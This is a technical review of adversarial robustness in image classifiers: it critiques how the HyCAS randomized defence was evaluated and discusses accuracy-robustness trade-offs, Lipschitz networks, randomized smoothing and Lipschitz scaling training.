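For the attack tests, Dhar and colleagues train HyCAS on adversarial examples. Their main CIFAR-10 result is 70.1% accuracy under 20 steps of PGD at 8/255. They also plot accuracy under 10 to 100 steps and at radii from 0.01 to 0.08. HyCAS is about ten points ahead at the largest radius. They use PGD and APGD on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet but give no AutoAttack results for either.

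The AutoAttack results cover four medical datasets: NIH-CXR, HAM10000, NCT-CRC-HE-100K (microscope images of colorectal tissue) and EyePACS (photographs of the retina). The figures below are percentages at 8/255, with the standard deviation over five training runs.

| Dataset | Adversarial training | CTRW | HyCAS | HyCAS, clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH-CXR | 74.2 ± 2.9 | 84.5 ± 2.5 | 86.9 ± 2.4 | 89.5 |
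| NCT-CRC-HE-100K | 76.3 ± 2.8 | 86.7 ± 2.4 | 88.2 ± 2.6 | 91.3 |
| HAM10000 | 54.2 ± 3.9 | 63.3 ± 3.5 | 65.8 ± 3.4 | 74.6 |
| EyePACS | 58.3 ± 2.8 | 69.7 ± 2.6 | 71.8 ± 2.8 | 77.6 |

HyCAS leads CTRW, which redraws random weights in an early layer, by 1.5 to 2.5 points across four datasets. Each lead is only about 0.9 to 1.5 times its standard error, so no single dataset is enough to establish an advantage, although HyCAS leads on all four. It leads ordinary adversarial training by 12 to 14 points.

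That larger lead comes from a test with the same weakness as the published tests of RPF and CTRW. The attacker builds the adversarial example against one fixed draw of the internal noise, and the system classifies it using a different draw.

Dhar and colleagues deny that the robustness comes from gradient masking. They argue that the gradients are well defined because the noise stays fixed during an attack, and that the robustness therefore comes from smoother gradients and a harder optimisation problem. But the gradient for one draw of the noise can be well defined and still differ from the average over many draws, which is what the attacker needs.

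The HyCAS paper's review of earlier work notes that attackers have often defeated uncertified random defences by averaging over the internal noise, but the paper doesn't report trying this stronger attack on HyCAS. In tests by Popovic and colleagues, averaging removed all of PNI's apparent gain. HyCAS might hold up better, especially if its Lipschitz constant really is small, but single-draw attacks cannot show this.

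There are also problems with how the attacks were set up or reported:

- **The PGD step is too large.** The stated step size is 20/255. The whole allowed range at radius 8/255 is only 16/255 wide, so every step overshoots and clipping sends each entry with a non-zero gradient to one end of its range. The attack can never try a smaller change to such an entry. The figure may be a misprint for 2/255, a common step size.
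- **Two attacks have identical results.** HyCAS's accuracy under PGD and APGD is the same to the decimal on all four medical datasets and at both 8/255 and 16/255. Even the standard deviations match. For ordinary adversarial training, APGD lowers accuracy by one to four points more than PGD does. One set of HyCAS results is probably a copy of the other.
- **The attack sometimes does almost nothing.** On NCT-CRC-HE-100K, APGD at 8/255 lowers HyCAS's accuracy from 91.3% to 90.4%. Ordinary adversarial training loses more than 14 points under the same attack.

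The 3.1-point empirical gain in the abstract is HyCAS's lead over CTRW on HAM10000 under APGD, so it relies on one of the duplicated figures. Under AutoAttack, the lead is 2.5 points.

### Whether one set of weights has both kinds of robustness

Dhar and colleagues use two training recipes. They add Gaussian noise to the training images for certified accuracy, and train on ℓ∞ adversarial examples for accuracy under attack. They say they report the best performance separately. The recipes produce networks with very different clean accuracy, as the table shows for the four medical datasets. The certified figures are for σ = 0.25, and the attack is AutoAttack at 8/255.

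| Dataset | Noise training: clean | Certified at 0.5 | Adversarial training: clean | Under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH-CXR | 81.6 | 61.9 | 89.5 | 86.9 |
| NCT-CRC-HE-100K | 95.4 | 63.1 | 91.3 | 88.2 |
| HAM10000 | 97.2 | 60.5 | 74.6 | 65.8 |
| EyePACS | 86.7 | 51.4 | 77.6 | 71.8 |

On HAM10000, the two clean accuracies differ by more than 22 points. The gap could arise because one comes from a vote over noisy images and the other from a single run. But Dhar and colleagues also describe different optimisation procedures for the two cases, so the results may come from two separately trained networks. If so, the certified network may have little ℓ∞ robustness, and the adversarially trained network may have few useful certificates. The results would then show only that one architecture can do well on either measure after suitable training, not that one network can do well on both.

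The ablation study comes closest to a joint result. It adds the parts of HyCAS one at a time, using CIFAR-10 and σ = 0.5.

| Variant | PGD, 20 steps, 8/255 | Certified at 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| Smoothing | 57.5 | 32.4 |
| + SNCAN | 61.2 | 36.9 |
| + RPFAN | 64.8 | 40.2 |
| + FDPAN | 66.7 | 42.3 |
| + random masks | 70.1 | 44.3 |

Dhar and colleagues state that every variant uses the same backbone, noise level and objective. They take the steady rise in both columns as evidence that HyCAS does not trade one kind of robustness for the other. But the two numbers in a row may still come from different sets of weights. The first row suggests that they do. Its certified accuracy equals the result for ordinary smoothing with noise training, but its 57.5% accuracy under PGD is higher than the 52.2% that Dong and Xu report for an adversarially trained ResNet-18. A network trained only on Gaussian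 noise would be unlikely to reach 57.5% against a strong ℓ∞ attack.

In the last row, random masks add 3.4 points to accuracy under PGD, more than they add to certified accuracy. If the attack was computed with one random draw of the masks and tested on another, it would produce such a gain whether or not the masks made the network more robust.

Dhar and colleagues also plot certified ℓ2 accuracy and APGD accuracy against growing radii for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Both fall, as accuracy must when the allowed perturbation grows, even for a single network measured in a single norm. Dhar and colleagues describe this as a trade-off in which a larger certified radius reduces empirical robustness, but showing such a trade-off would require training several networks and plotting each one's certified accuracy at a fixed ℓ2 radius against its accuracy at a fixed ℓ∞ radius.

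Suppose a single network had all the reported CIFAR-10 results and its certificates were valid. An ℓ2 certificate needs a radius of at least 1.74 to cover all ℓ∞ perturbations of up to 8/255, and HyCAS certifies between 12.5% and 23.4% of images at that radius. The certificates would therefore support at most about a third of the 70.1% accuracy reported under PGD, and the attack tests would be the only evidence for the rest.

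### What HyCAS requires in computation

HyCAS needs about 15 times the computation of the network it replaces. These figures are for one image on a fast graphics card.

| | Parameters | Operations | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-110, CIFAR-10 | 27.6M | 8.1 billion | 0.33 ms |
| with HyCAS | 57.8M | 126.5 billion | 5.14 ms |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 23.3M | 113.8 billion | 4.62 ms |
| with HyCAS | 102.7M | 1,682.5 billion | 68.3 ms |

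At these speeds, the 100,100 runs needed to certify one image take almost nine minutes on CIFAR-10 and nearly two hours on ImageNet. Certifying the 500 ImageNet test images would take about 40 days on one card. Processing many noisy copies at once could shorten this considerably.

The plain ResNet-110 is unusually large, at 27.6 million parameters. At its normal width for CIFAR-10, this network has about 1.7 million, and the larger figure matches a version four times as wide. If the smoothing baselines use the normal width, part of HyCAS's gain may come from a much larger network.

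Dhar and colleagues list the amount of computation HyCAS needs as a limitation and recommend it for offline or nearly real-time use. They say their theory covers only ℓ2, and they do not claim that the margin radius is always larger than the smoothing radius. The two certificates rest on different assumptions, so they say the larger radius depends on how training shapes the margins. They list tighter ℓ∞ certificates and faster certification as future work.

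### The follow-up, HySCAN

Dhar, Pandey and other researchers followed HyCAS with HySCAN, introduced in *Does a Hybrid Space-Aware Randomized Defense Improve Empirical and Certified Adversarial Robustness?* at the ICML conference in 2026. MedUni Wien's *Papers at ICML 2026* (2026) lists Zaidi, another HyCAS author, among the HySCAN paper's authors. HySCAN combines random weights with random attention noise in the features during both training and classification. In the abstract, the researchers claim gains over earlier defences of up to 9.6% in certified robustness and 5% in empirical robustness, with no loss of clean accuracy.

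HySCAN's abstract does not mention a Lipschitz constraint, on which HyCAS based its margin certificate. Without one, a certificate for HySCAN would have to come from Gaussian noise on the image. HySCAN's empirical gain raises the same question as that of HyCAS, because HySCAN relies on random weights, as CTRW does. An attack on HySCAN has to average its gradients over draws of both the weights and the feature noise.

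## What robustness costs in clean accuracy

After ordinary training, a ResNet-18 labels about 93% of unperturbed CIFAR-10 test images correctly. Robust training of similar networks lowers that figure by 4 to 30 percentage points, depending on the method and the perturbation radius. Theorists have found data on which such a loss is unavoidable, but for photographs the main cause seems to be a shortage of training data.

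### Clean accuracy side by side

In the table, the standard CIFAR-10 result comes from Chiron and colleagues, the LipNeXt results from Hu and colleagues, the smoothed CIFAR-10 results from Sun and colleagues, and the smoothed ImageNet results from Cohen and colleagues. The 76% for the standard ResNet-50 is the usual figure.

| Clean accuracy (%) | CIFAR-10 | Network, extra data | ImageNet | Network, extra data |
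|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 93.0 | ResNet-18 (11M), none | about 76 | ResNet-50 (26M), none |
| Lipschitz | 85.0 | LipNeXt (256M), none | 57.0 | LipNeXt (2B), none |
| Lipschitz, extra data | 92.7 | LipNeXt (512M), generated | 52.3 | BRONet (86M), generated |
| Smoothed, σ = 0.25 | 86.6 | denoiser and pretrained classifier | 67 | ResNet-50, none |
| Smoothed, σ = 0.5 | 73.5 | same | 57 | same |
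| Smoothed, σ = 1.0 | 48.0 | same | 44 | same |
| ℓ∞ adversarial training | 84.2 | ResNet-18, none | – | – |
| ℓ∞ adversarial training, extra data | 93.6 | over 350M, generated | 78.8 | about 200M, more photographs |

On ImageNet, the fairest comparison is between the standard and smoothed ResNet-50 networks. Smoothing lowers clean accuracy by about 9 percentage points at σ = 0.25, 19 at σ = 0.5 and 32 at σ = 1.0. Denoised smoothing has higher clean accuracy, at 74.4% for σ = 0.5 and 56.0% for σ = 1.0, but its two networks together have more than thirty times as many parameters as a ResNet-50. Standard networks of that size can exceed 85%.

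The small gap in CIFAR-10 accuracy between LipNeXt, at 92.7%, and the ResNet-18 beside it is not a reliable measure of the accuracy lost to robustness. LipNeXt has 512 million parameters and was trained on generated images, while the ResNet-18 has 11 million and was trained without them. Large standard networks pretrained on extra photographs exceed 99%. The 93.6% for adversarial training has the same problem. A claim of no accuracy loss, such as the one in HySCAN's abstract, needs a baseline with the same architecture, data and training time.

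The target radius also affects the cost. LipNeXt's 57.0% on ImageNet is for radius 36/255, and training for radius 1 lowers it to 41.0%.

### Where the accuracy goes

Under a Lipschitz constraint, a larger margin on one image can force a smaller margin on nearby images of other classes. Suppose the logit vector has Lipschitz constant 1, and a cat image and a dog image are a distance D apart. The cat logit minus the dog logit can change by at most √2 · D between them. This difference must be positive at the cat and negative at the dog for both to be classified correctly, so the two margins add up to at most √2 · D. If D is 2 and the margins are equal, each is at most 1.41, and neither image's correct class can get more than about 80% probability. If many cat images surround one unusual dog image, the network can lower its average training loss by misclassifying the dog.

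Noise hides the details that distinguish similar images. If two equally likely images are a distance D apart, a classifier shown a single noisy copy can identify the original with an accuracy of at most Φ(D/2σ). For D = 1, this limit is 98% at σ = 0.25, 84% at σ = 0.5 and 69% at σ = 1.0. A vote over many noisy copies can still give the right label if the classifier picks it only slightly more often than any other, but not if nearby images of another class lead the classifier to pick that class more often.

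A denoiser cannot recover details that the noise has hidden. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* shows that one-step denoising returns the original image plus σ times the error in the predicted noise. On 3,000 CIFAR-10 images, the distance between original and denoised images grew with σ, both in ℓ2 and in a measure of perceived difference. As σ grows, the classifier therefore receives images less like its training data.

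Adversarial training stops a network from using features that predict the label but are easy to perturb. In *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, Prach and Lampert (2024) looked for such features in CIFAR-10 using principal components, which are directions in image space ordered by how much the images vary along them. After they removed the first 512 of the 3,072 components, which left about 2% of the variance, a standard network still reached about 85% test accuracy. With only the last 1,024 components, which hold 0.02% of the variance, it reached 39%.

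The entries of CIFAR-10 images have a standard deviation of about 0.25, so two images typically differ by an ℓ2 distance of about 0.28 in those last 1,024 components. Perturbing each image by an ℓ2 length of 0.14 (36/255) could make them identical there. In components that hold 2% of the variance, the typical distance is about 2.8. An ℓ2 perturbation of 36/255 is far too small to remove that difference, but an ℓ∞ attack at 8/255 can reach an ℓ2 length of 1.74 and could remove much of it.

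The directions that are hardest to perturb predict the label poorly. The first 16 principal components account for 72% of the variance, but a standard network using them reached about 43% test accuracy. Prach and Lampert then combined these 16 with components 513 to 3,072. Standard training reached 86% accuracy on this data, while robust training reached 35% robust test accuracy.

### A distribution on which the cost is unavoidable

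In *Robustness may be at odds with accuracy* (2019), Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues prove that on some data every classifier must trade accuracy for robustness. As in Tramèr and Boneh's example of conflicting attacks, the data has many weak features and one strong feature that matches the label on, say, 95% of inputs.

With the same numbers as in that example, the weak features together predict the label almost perfectly, but an ℓ∞ attacker with a radius of 0.144 can make them look like those of the opposite label. This leads to the trade-off as follows:

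1. On 5% of clean inputs, the strong feature is wrong and the weak ones are right. To exceed 95% clean accuracy, a classifier must sometimes follow the weak features when the two kinds disagree.
2. On the other 95%, the attack creates the same kind of disagreement, but now the strong feature is right. The classifier cannot distinguish these inputs from the clean ones in step 1.
3. If the classifier follows the weak features in a share q of disagreements, its clean accuracy is at most (95 + 5q)% and its robust accuracy is at most 95(1 − q)%.

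Each point of clean accuracy above 95% therefore lowers the maximum robust accuracy by 19 points. A classifier with 96% clean accuracy has at most 76% robust accuracy, and one with 99% has at most 19%. More data or a larger network would not raise these limits, because they apply to every classifier.

On this data, ℓ∞ robustness greatly reduces clean accuracy, but ℓ2 robustness at the usual radius hardly reduces it. The average positions of the two classes are 8 apart in ℓ2 distance, so a perturbation of length 0.5 barely moves an input towards the other class. A classifier that uses only the weak features would keep more than 99.9% accuracy under that attack.

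### Why photographs may be different

Tsipras and colleagues' example requires an attack strong enough to make inputs of one class look like inputs of the other. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A closer look at accuracy vs. robustness*, measured the distances between classes in several image datasets and found them larger than the usual attack radii. In CIFAR-10, the closest training images with different labels are about 0.21 apart in ℓ∞. The cubes of radius 8/255 around two images overlap only if the images are within 0.063 of each other. A classifier that gives every point the label of the nearest training image would therefore be accurate and robust on the training set.

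This shows that a suitable classifier exists for those images, but not that anyone can learn one that works on new photographs. Copying the label of the nearest training image works poorly on them. Prach and Lampert point to human vision as better evidence, because people are usually both accurate and unaffected by small perturbations.

A Lipschitz constraint does not rule out an accurate classifier either. Béthune, Boissin and colleagues (2021) note in *Pay attention to your loss* that dividing a network's logits by its Lipschitz constant gives a 1-Lipschitz network with the same labels. The division also shrinks the margins, so it is of little use by itself. But for two classes, they also consider the signed distance to the decision boundary, which is positive on one side and negative on the other. This function has a Lipschitz constant of 1 however complicated the boundary is, and its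 absolute value is the exact distance an attacker must move an input to reach the boundary. If the classes are separated, some 1-Lipschitz network can therefore label every input correctly.

Béthune and colleagues showed that such networks can fit difficult boundaries in practice by training one to 99.96% accuracy on CIFAR-100 images with random labels. This result gives no evidence about accuracy on new images.

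They blame the loss for much of the low accuracy of earlier 1-Lipschitz networks. For two classes, the loss on an image with label y and network output f(x) is

log(1 + e^(−τ·y·f(x)))

where τ is the temperature. Suppose one image is correct with an output 0.5 on the right side of the boundary, and another is wrong by the same amount. With τ = 1, the wrong image has only 1.6 times as much influence on the next weight update. The network can then reduce its loss by increasing margins that are already large enough. With τ = 20, the wrong image has about 22,000 times as much influence, so training concentrates on correcting mistakes. (Some papers divide by the temperature instead, which reverses its effect.)

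As τ approaches zero, training maximises the average certified radius, counting the radius as negative for misclassified inputs. The resulting classifier can misclassify almost half of all inputs even when the classes do not overlap. At very high τ, the network behaves like an unconstrained one. With a well-chosen loss, a 1-Lipschitz network of the kind Béthune and colleagues used reached 88.2% validation accuracy on CIFAR-10 with only 0.4 million parameters.

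Prach and Lampert confirmed the importance of the loss by training a single 1-Lipschitz architecture with different losses. One loss gave 93.2% clean accuracy, which matches a standard ResNet-18. Another gave 61.7% certified accuracy at an ℓ2 radius of 36/255, but no loss gave both results at once.

### The law of robustness

Part of the cost might come from networks being too small. The law of robustness, a theorem by Bubeck and Sellke, concerns networks that fit n noisy training labels more closely than the noise should allow. More, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Does Order Matter*, explain that fitting the labels smoothly takes far more parameters than fitting them at all. If each input has d entries and the network has p parameters, its Lipschitz constant must be at least of order

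√(nd / p)

A constant near 1 therefore requires about n · d parameters. That is about 150 million for CIFAR-10, which the 256-million-parameter LipNeXt exceeds, and about 190 billion for ImageNet, nearly a hundred times the size of the largest LipNeXt.

These figures are only rough guides, because the theorem leaves out constant factors and assumes that smooth functions stay close to their average on most inputs. Photographs also vary in far fewer than d independent ways, which would lower the requirement. Wu and colleagues later removed the assumption about the data, but their lower bound on the Lipschitz constant grows only as n^(1/d). This is about 1.004 for CIFAR-10, so the bound hardly constrains the network.

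Even a large enough network may not be robust on new images. More and colleagues show that if a network has Lipschitz constant L and average squared training error E, an attack of length ρ can raise that error to at most (√E + Lρ)². But on new images, the error cannot be smaller than the variance of the label noise. If this variance is 0.04 and a network with L = 1 has memorised every training label, then at radius 36/255 its error is at most 0.02 on attacked training images but at least 0.04 on new images, and a smaller L would widen this guaranteed gap.

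Prach and Lampert observed a similar gap on CIFAR-10. After 3,000 epochs without data augmentation, a 1-Lipschitz network had almost perfect certified accuracy on the training images, even at radius 1, but much lower certified accuracy on the test images. This also weakens Béthune and colleagues' claim that 1-Lipschitz networks can be arbitrarily large without risk of overfitting if the margin is chosen well. Their guarantee holds for any 1-Lipschitz architecture, but the number of images it requires grows exponentially with the input dimension d.

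### How much data robust classification needs

Prach and Lampert prove that robust learning can require exponentially more data than ordinary learning, even when a perfect robust classifier exists. Their example for 50,000 training images has 22 strong features, each +1 or −1 at random, and one weak feature. The label is a fixed but arbitrary function of the strong features. The weak feature has the label's sign but a tiny magnitude.

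An ordinary classifier can predict the label perfectly from the weak feature alone. A robust one cannot use that feature, because an attacker can set it to zero. It must instead learn the label for each of about 4.2 million combinations of strong features. The training set covers at most 1.2% of these, and the classifier can only guess on the rest, so its average robust accuracy over all such functions is at most 50.6%.

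Photographs have more structure than an arbitrary function, so this is a worst case. Prach and Lampert measured the effect of data on real networks by training 1-Lipschitz networks on subsets of CIFAR-10 with total computation fixed. Each doubling of the data raised certified accuracy at 36/255 by about five points. If that rate continued, going from 62% to 90% would take about fifty times as much data. It would probably take more, because their MNIST results flatten as accuracy approaches 100%. Extra computation on the same data helped much less.

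According to a study of scaling trends in ℓ∞ adversarial training, reaching human performance on CIFAR-10 with current techniques would take far more computation than training recent large language models.

Generated images provide some of the missing data. Hu and colleagues trained the 256-million-parameter LipNeXt with and without them. Adding them raised clean accuracy from 85.0% to 88.2% and certified accuracy at radius 108/255 from 43.3% to 54.9%. Doubling the network's size then raised clean accuracy by another 4.5 points, more than the generated images had, but certified accuracy at that radius by only 0.9 points.

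### Choosing the noise level

The simplest way to trade clean accuracy against robustness in smoothing is to change the noise level σ. However, of the three noise levels in the table, only σ = 1.0 certifies any CIFAR-10 images at the ℓ2 radius needed to cover ℓ∞ perturbations of up to 8/255, and its clean accuracy is 48.0%. Dual smoothing certifies slightly more images at that radius and has 70.5% clean accuracy.

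A defender can also train the classifier to tolerate the denoiser's errors. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* searches for noise that the denoiser handles badly and trains the classifier on the resulting images. It reports higher certified accuracy on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. The certificate stays valid, but the method is not designed for ℓ∞ robustness.

### Lipschitz scaling training

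For a Lipschitz network, the user can set the balance between clean accuracy and robustness through the temperature or the constant L, since multiplying the logits by τ has the same effect as allowing a Lipschitz constant of τ. Lipschitz scaling training (LiST), from Chiron and colleagues, chooses L automatically by checking whether the network is calibrated, meaning that its confidence matches its accuracy. A calibrated network is right on about 80% of the images it classifies with 80% confidence.

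LiST works as follows:

1. It sets aside 10% of the training images.
2. After each epoch, it finds the number T by which the logits should be divided to give the best-calibrated probabilities on those images.
3. It replaces L with L/T. An overconfident network has T above 1, so its constant shrinks. An underconfident one gets a larger constant.
4. Once L settles, it fixes L and continues training on all the images.

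Dividing the logits by T after training does not change any certified radius, but changing L during training does, because the network then learns different features. On CIFAR-10, L settled near 35 when started at values between 0.01 and 10.

The user can still favour robustness with an offset ξ, which the loss subtracts from the correct class's logit so that this logit has to exceed the others by a larger margin. The table gives CIFAR-10 results for ResNet-18 networks, with layers adapted for the Lipschitz versions.

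| CIFAR-10 (%) | Clean | Certified, ℓ2 36/255 | AutoAttack, ℓ2 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 93.0 | – | 0.3 |
| PGD training | 87.0 | – | 61.9 |
| L = 1 | 63.1 | 55.9 | 47.5 |
| L = 4 | 78.2 | 62.1 | 51.8 |
| L = 32 | 86.7 | 30.8 | 41.9 |
| L = 128 | 88.6 | 0.8 | 32.8 |
| LiST, ξ = 0 | 86.6 | 34.5 | 43.3 |
| LiST, ξ = 3 | 76.9 | 63.1 | 53.0 |

LiST gives about the same balance as a well-chosen fixed constant. With ξ = 0 it is close to L = 32, and with ξ = 3 it is close to L = 4. However, LiST is better calibrated and avoids training a separate network for each value of L. Too small a constant hurts on every measure, as L = 1 is worse than L = 4 in all three columns.

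Relaxing L weakens the certificate much faster than it weakens robustness to attacks. Between L = 4 and L = 128, certified accuracy falls by 61 points, while accuracy under a larger attack falls by 19. The PGD-trained network has about the same clean accuracy as the L = 32 network, but its accuracy under attack is 20 points higher. At this level of clean accuracy, a defender who wants a Lipschitz certificate gives up a good deal of empirical ℓ2 robustness. Chiron and colleagues report no ℓ∞ attacks, and a certificate at ℓ2 radius 36/255 covers ℓ∞ perturbations only up to 0.65/255.

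One of LiST's certified results is uncertain. The main results give 34.5% for ξ = 0, with a standard deviation of 1.8 points over three runs, but the ablation study gives 25.8% for what seems to be the same setting.

The ablation study also shows that more training data can reduce certified accuracy. With 10,000 training images, LiST selected L = 15.7 and reached 77.4% clean and 37.6% certified accuracy. With all 50,000, it selected L = 34.7, and clean accuracy rose to 86.9% while certified accuracy fell to 25.8%. The extra data led LiST to select a larger constant, which favours clean accuracy.

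### Mixing a standard and a robust classifier

A defender can also average the class probabilities of a standard network and a robust one. If the robust network has weight α, the mixture's probabilities are

(1 − α) · p_standard + α · p_robust

On a clean image where the robust network has low confidence, a confident standard network determines the label, which can raise clean accuracy. But an attacker can make the standard network confidently wrong, and in the worst case it puts its full weight, 1 − α, on one wrong class. The mixture is still right if the robust network's probability for the correct class exceeds its probability for every other class by more than (1 − α)/α, which is possible only if α is above 1/2. With α = 0.75, this margin must exceed 1/3 on every image the attacker is allowed to produce.

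Mixing therefore shrinks an ℓ2 certificate. Suppose the robust part is a smoothed classifier with σ = 0.5 that uses its vote shares as probabilities. If the correct class wins 90% of the votes, the smoothed classifier alone has a certified radius of 0.64. In a mixture with α = 0.75, the correct class's share must stay above two thirds instead of one half, which reduces the radius to 0.43. Images whose correct class wins less than two thirds of the votes lose their certificates.

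The same condition applies in ℓ∞, with an adversarially trained network as the robust part. Mixing reduces robustness only slightly if that network is much more confident when it is right than when it is wrong, even under attack. However, it is usually impossible to prove a lower bound on the network's margin throughout the ℓ∞ ball, so robustness has to be tested by attacking the whole mixture. Attacking the robust network alone would miss perturbations that leave its label correct but reduce its margin enough for the standard network to change the mixture's prediction.
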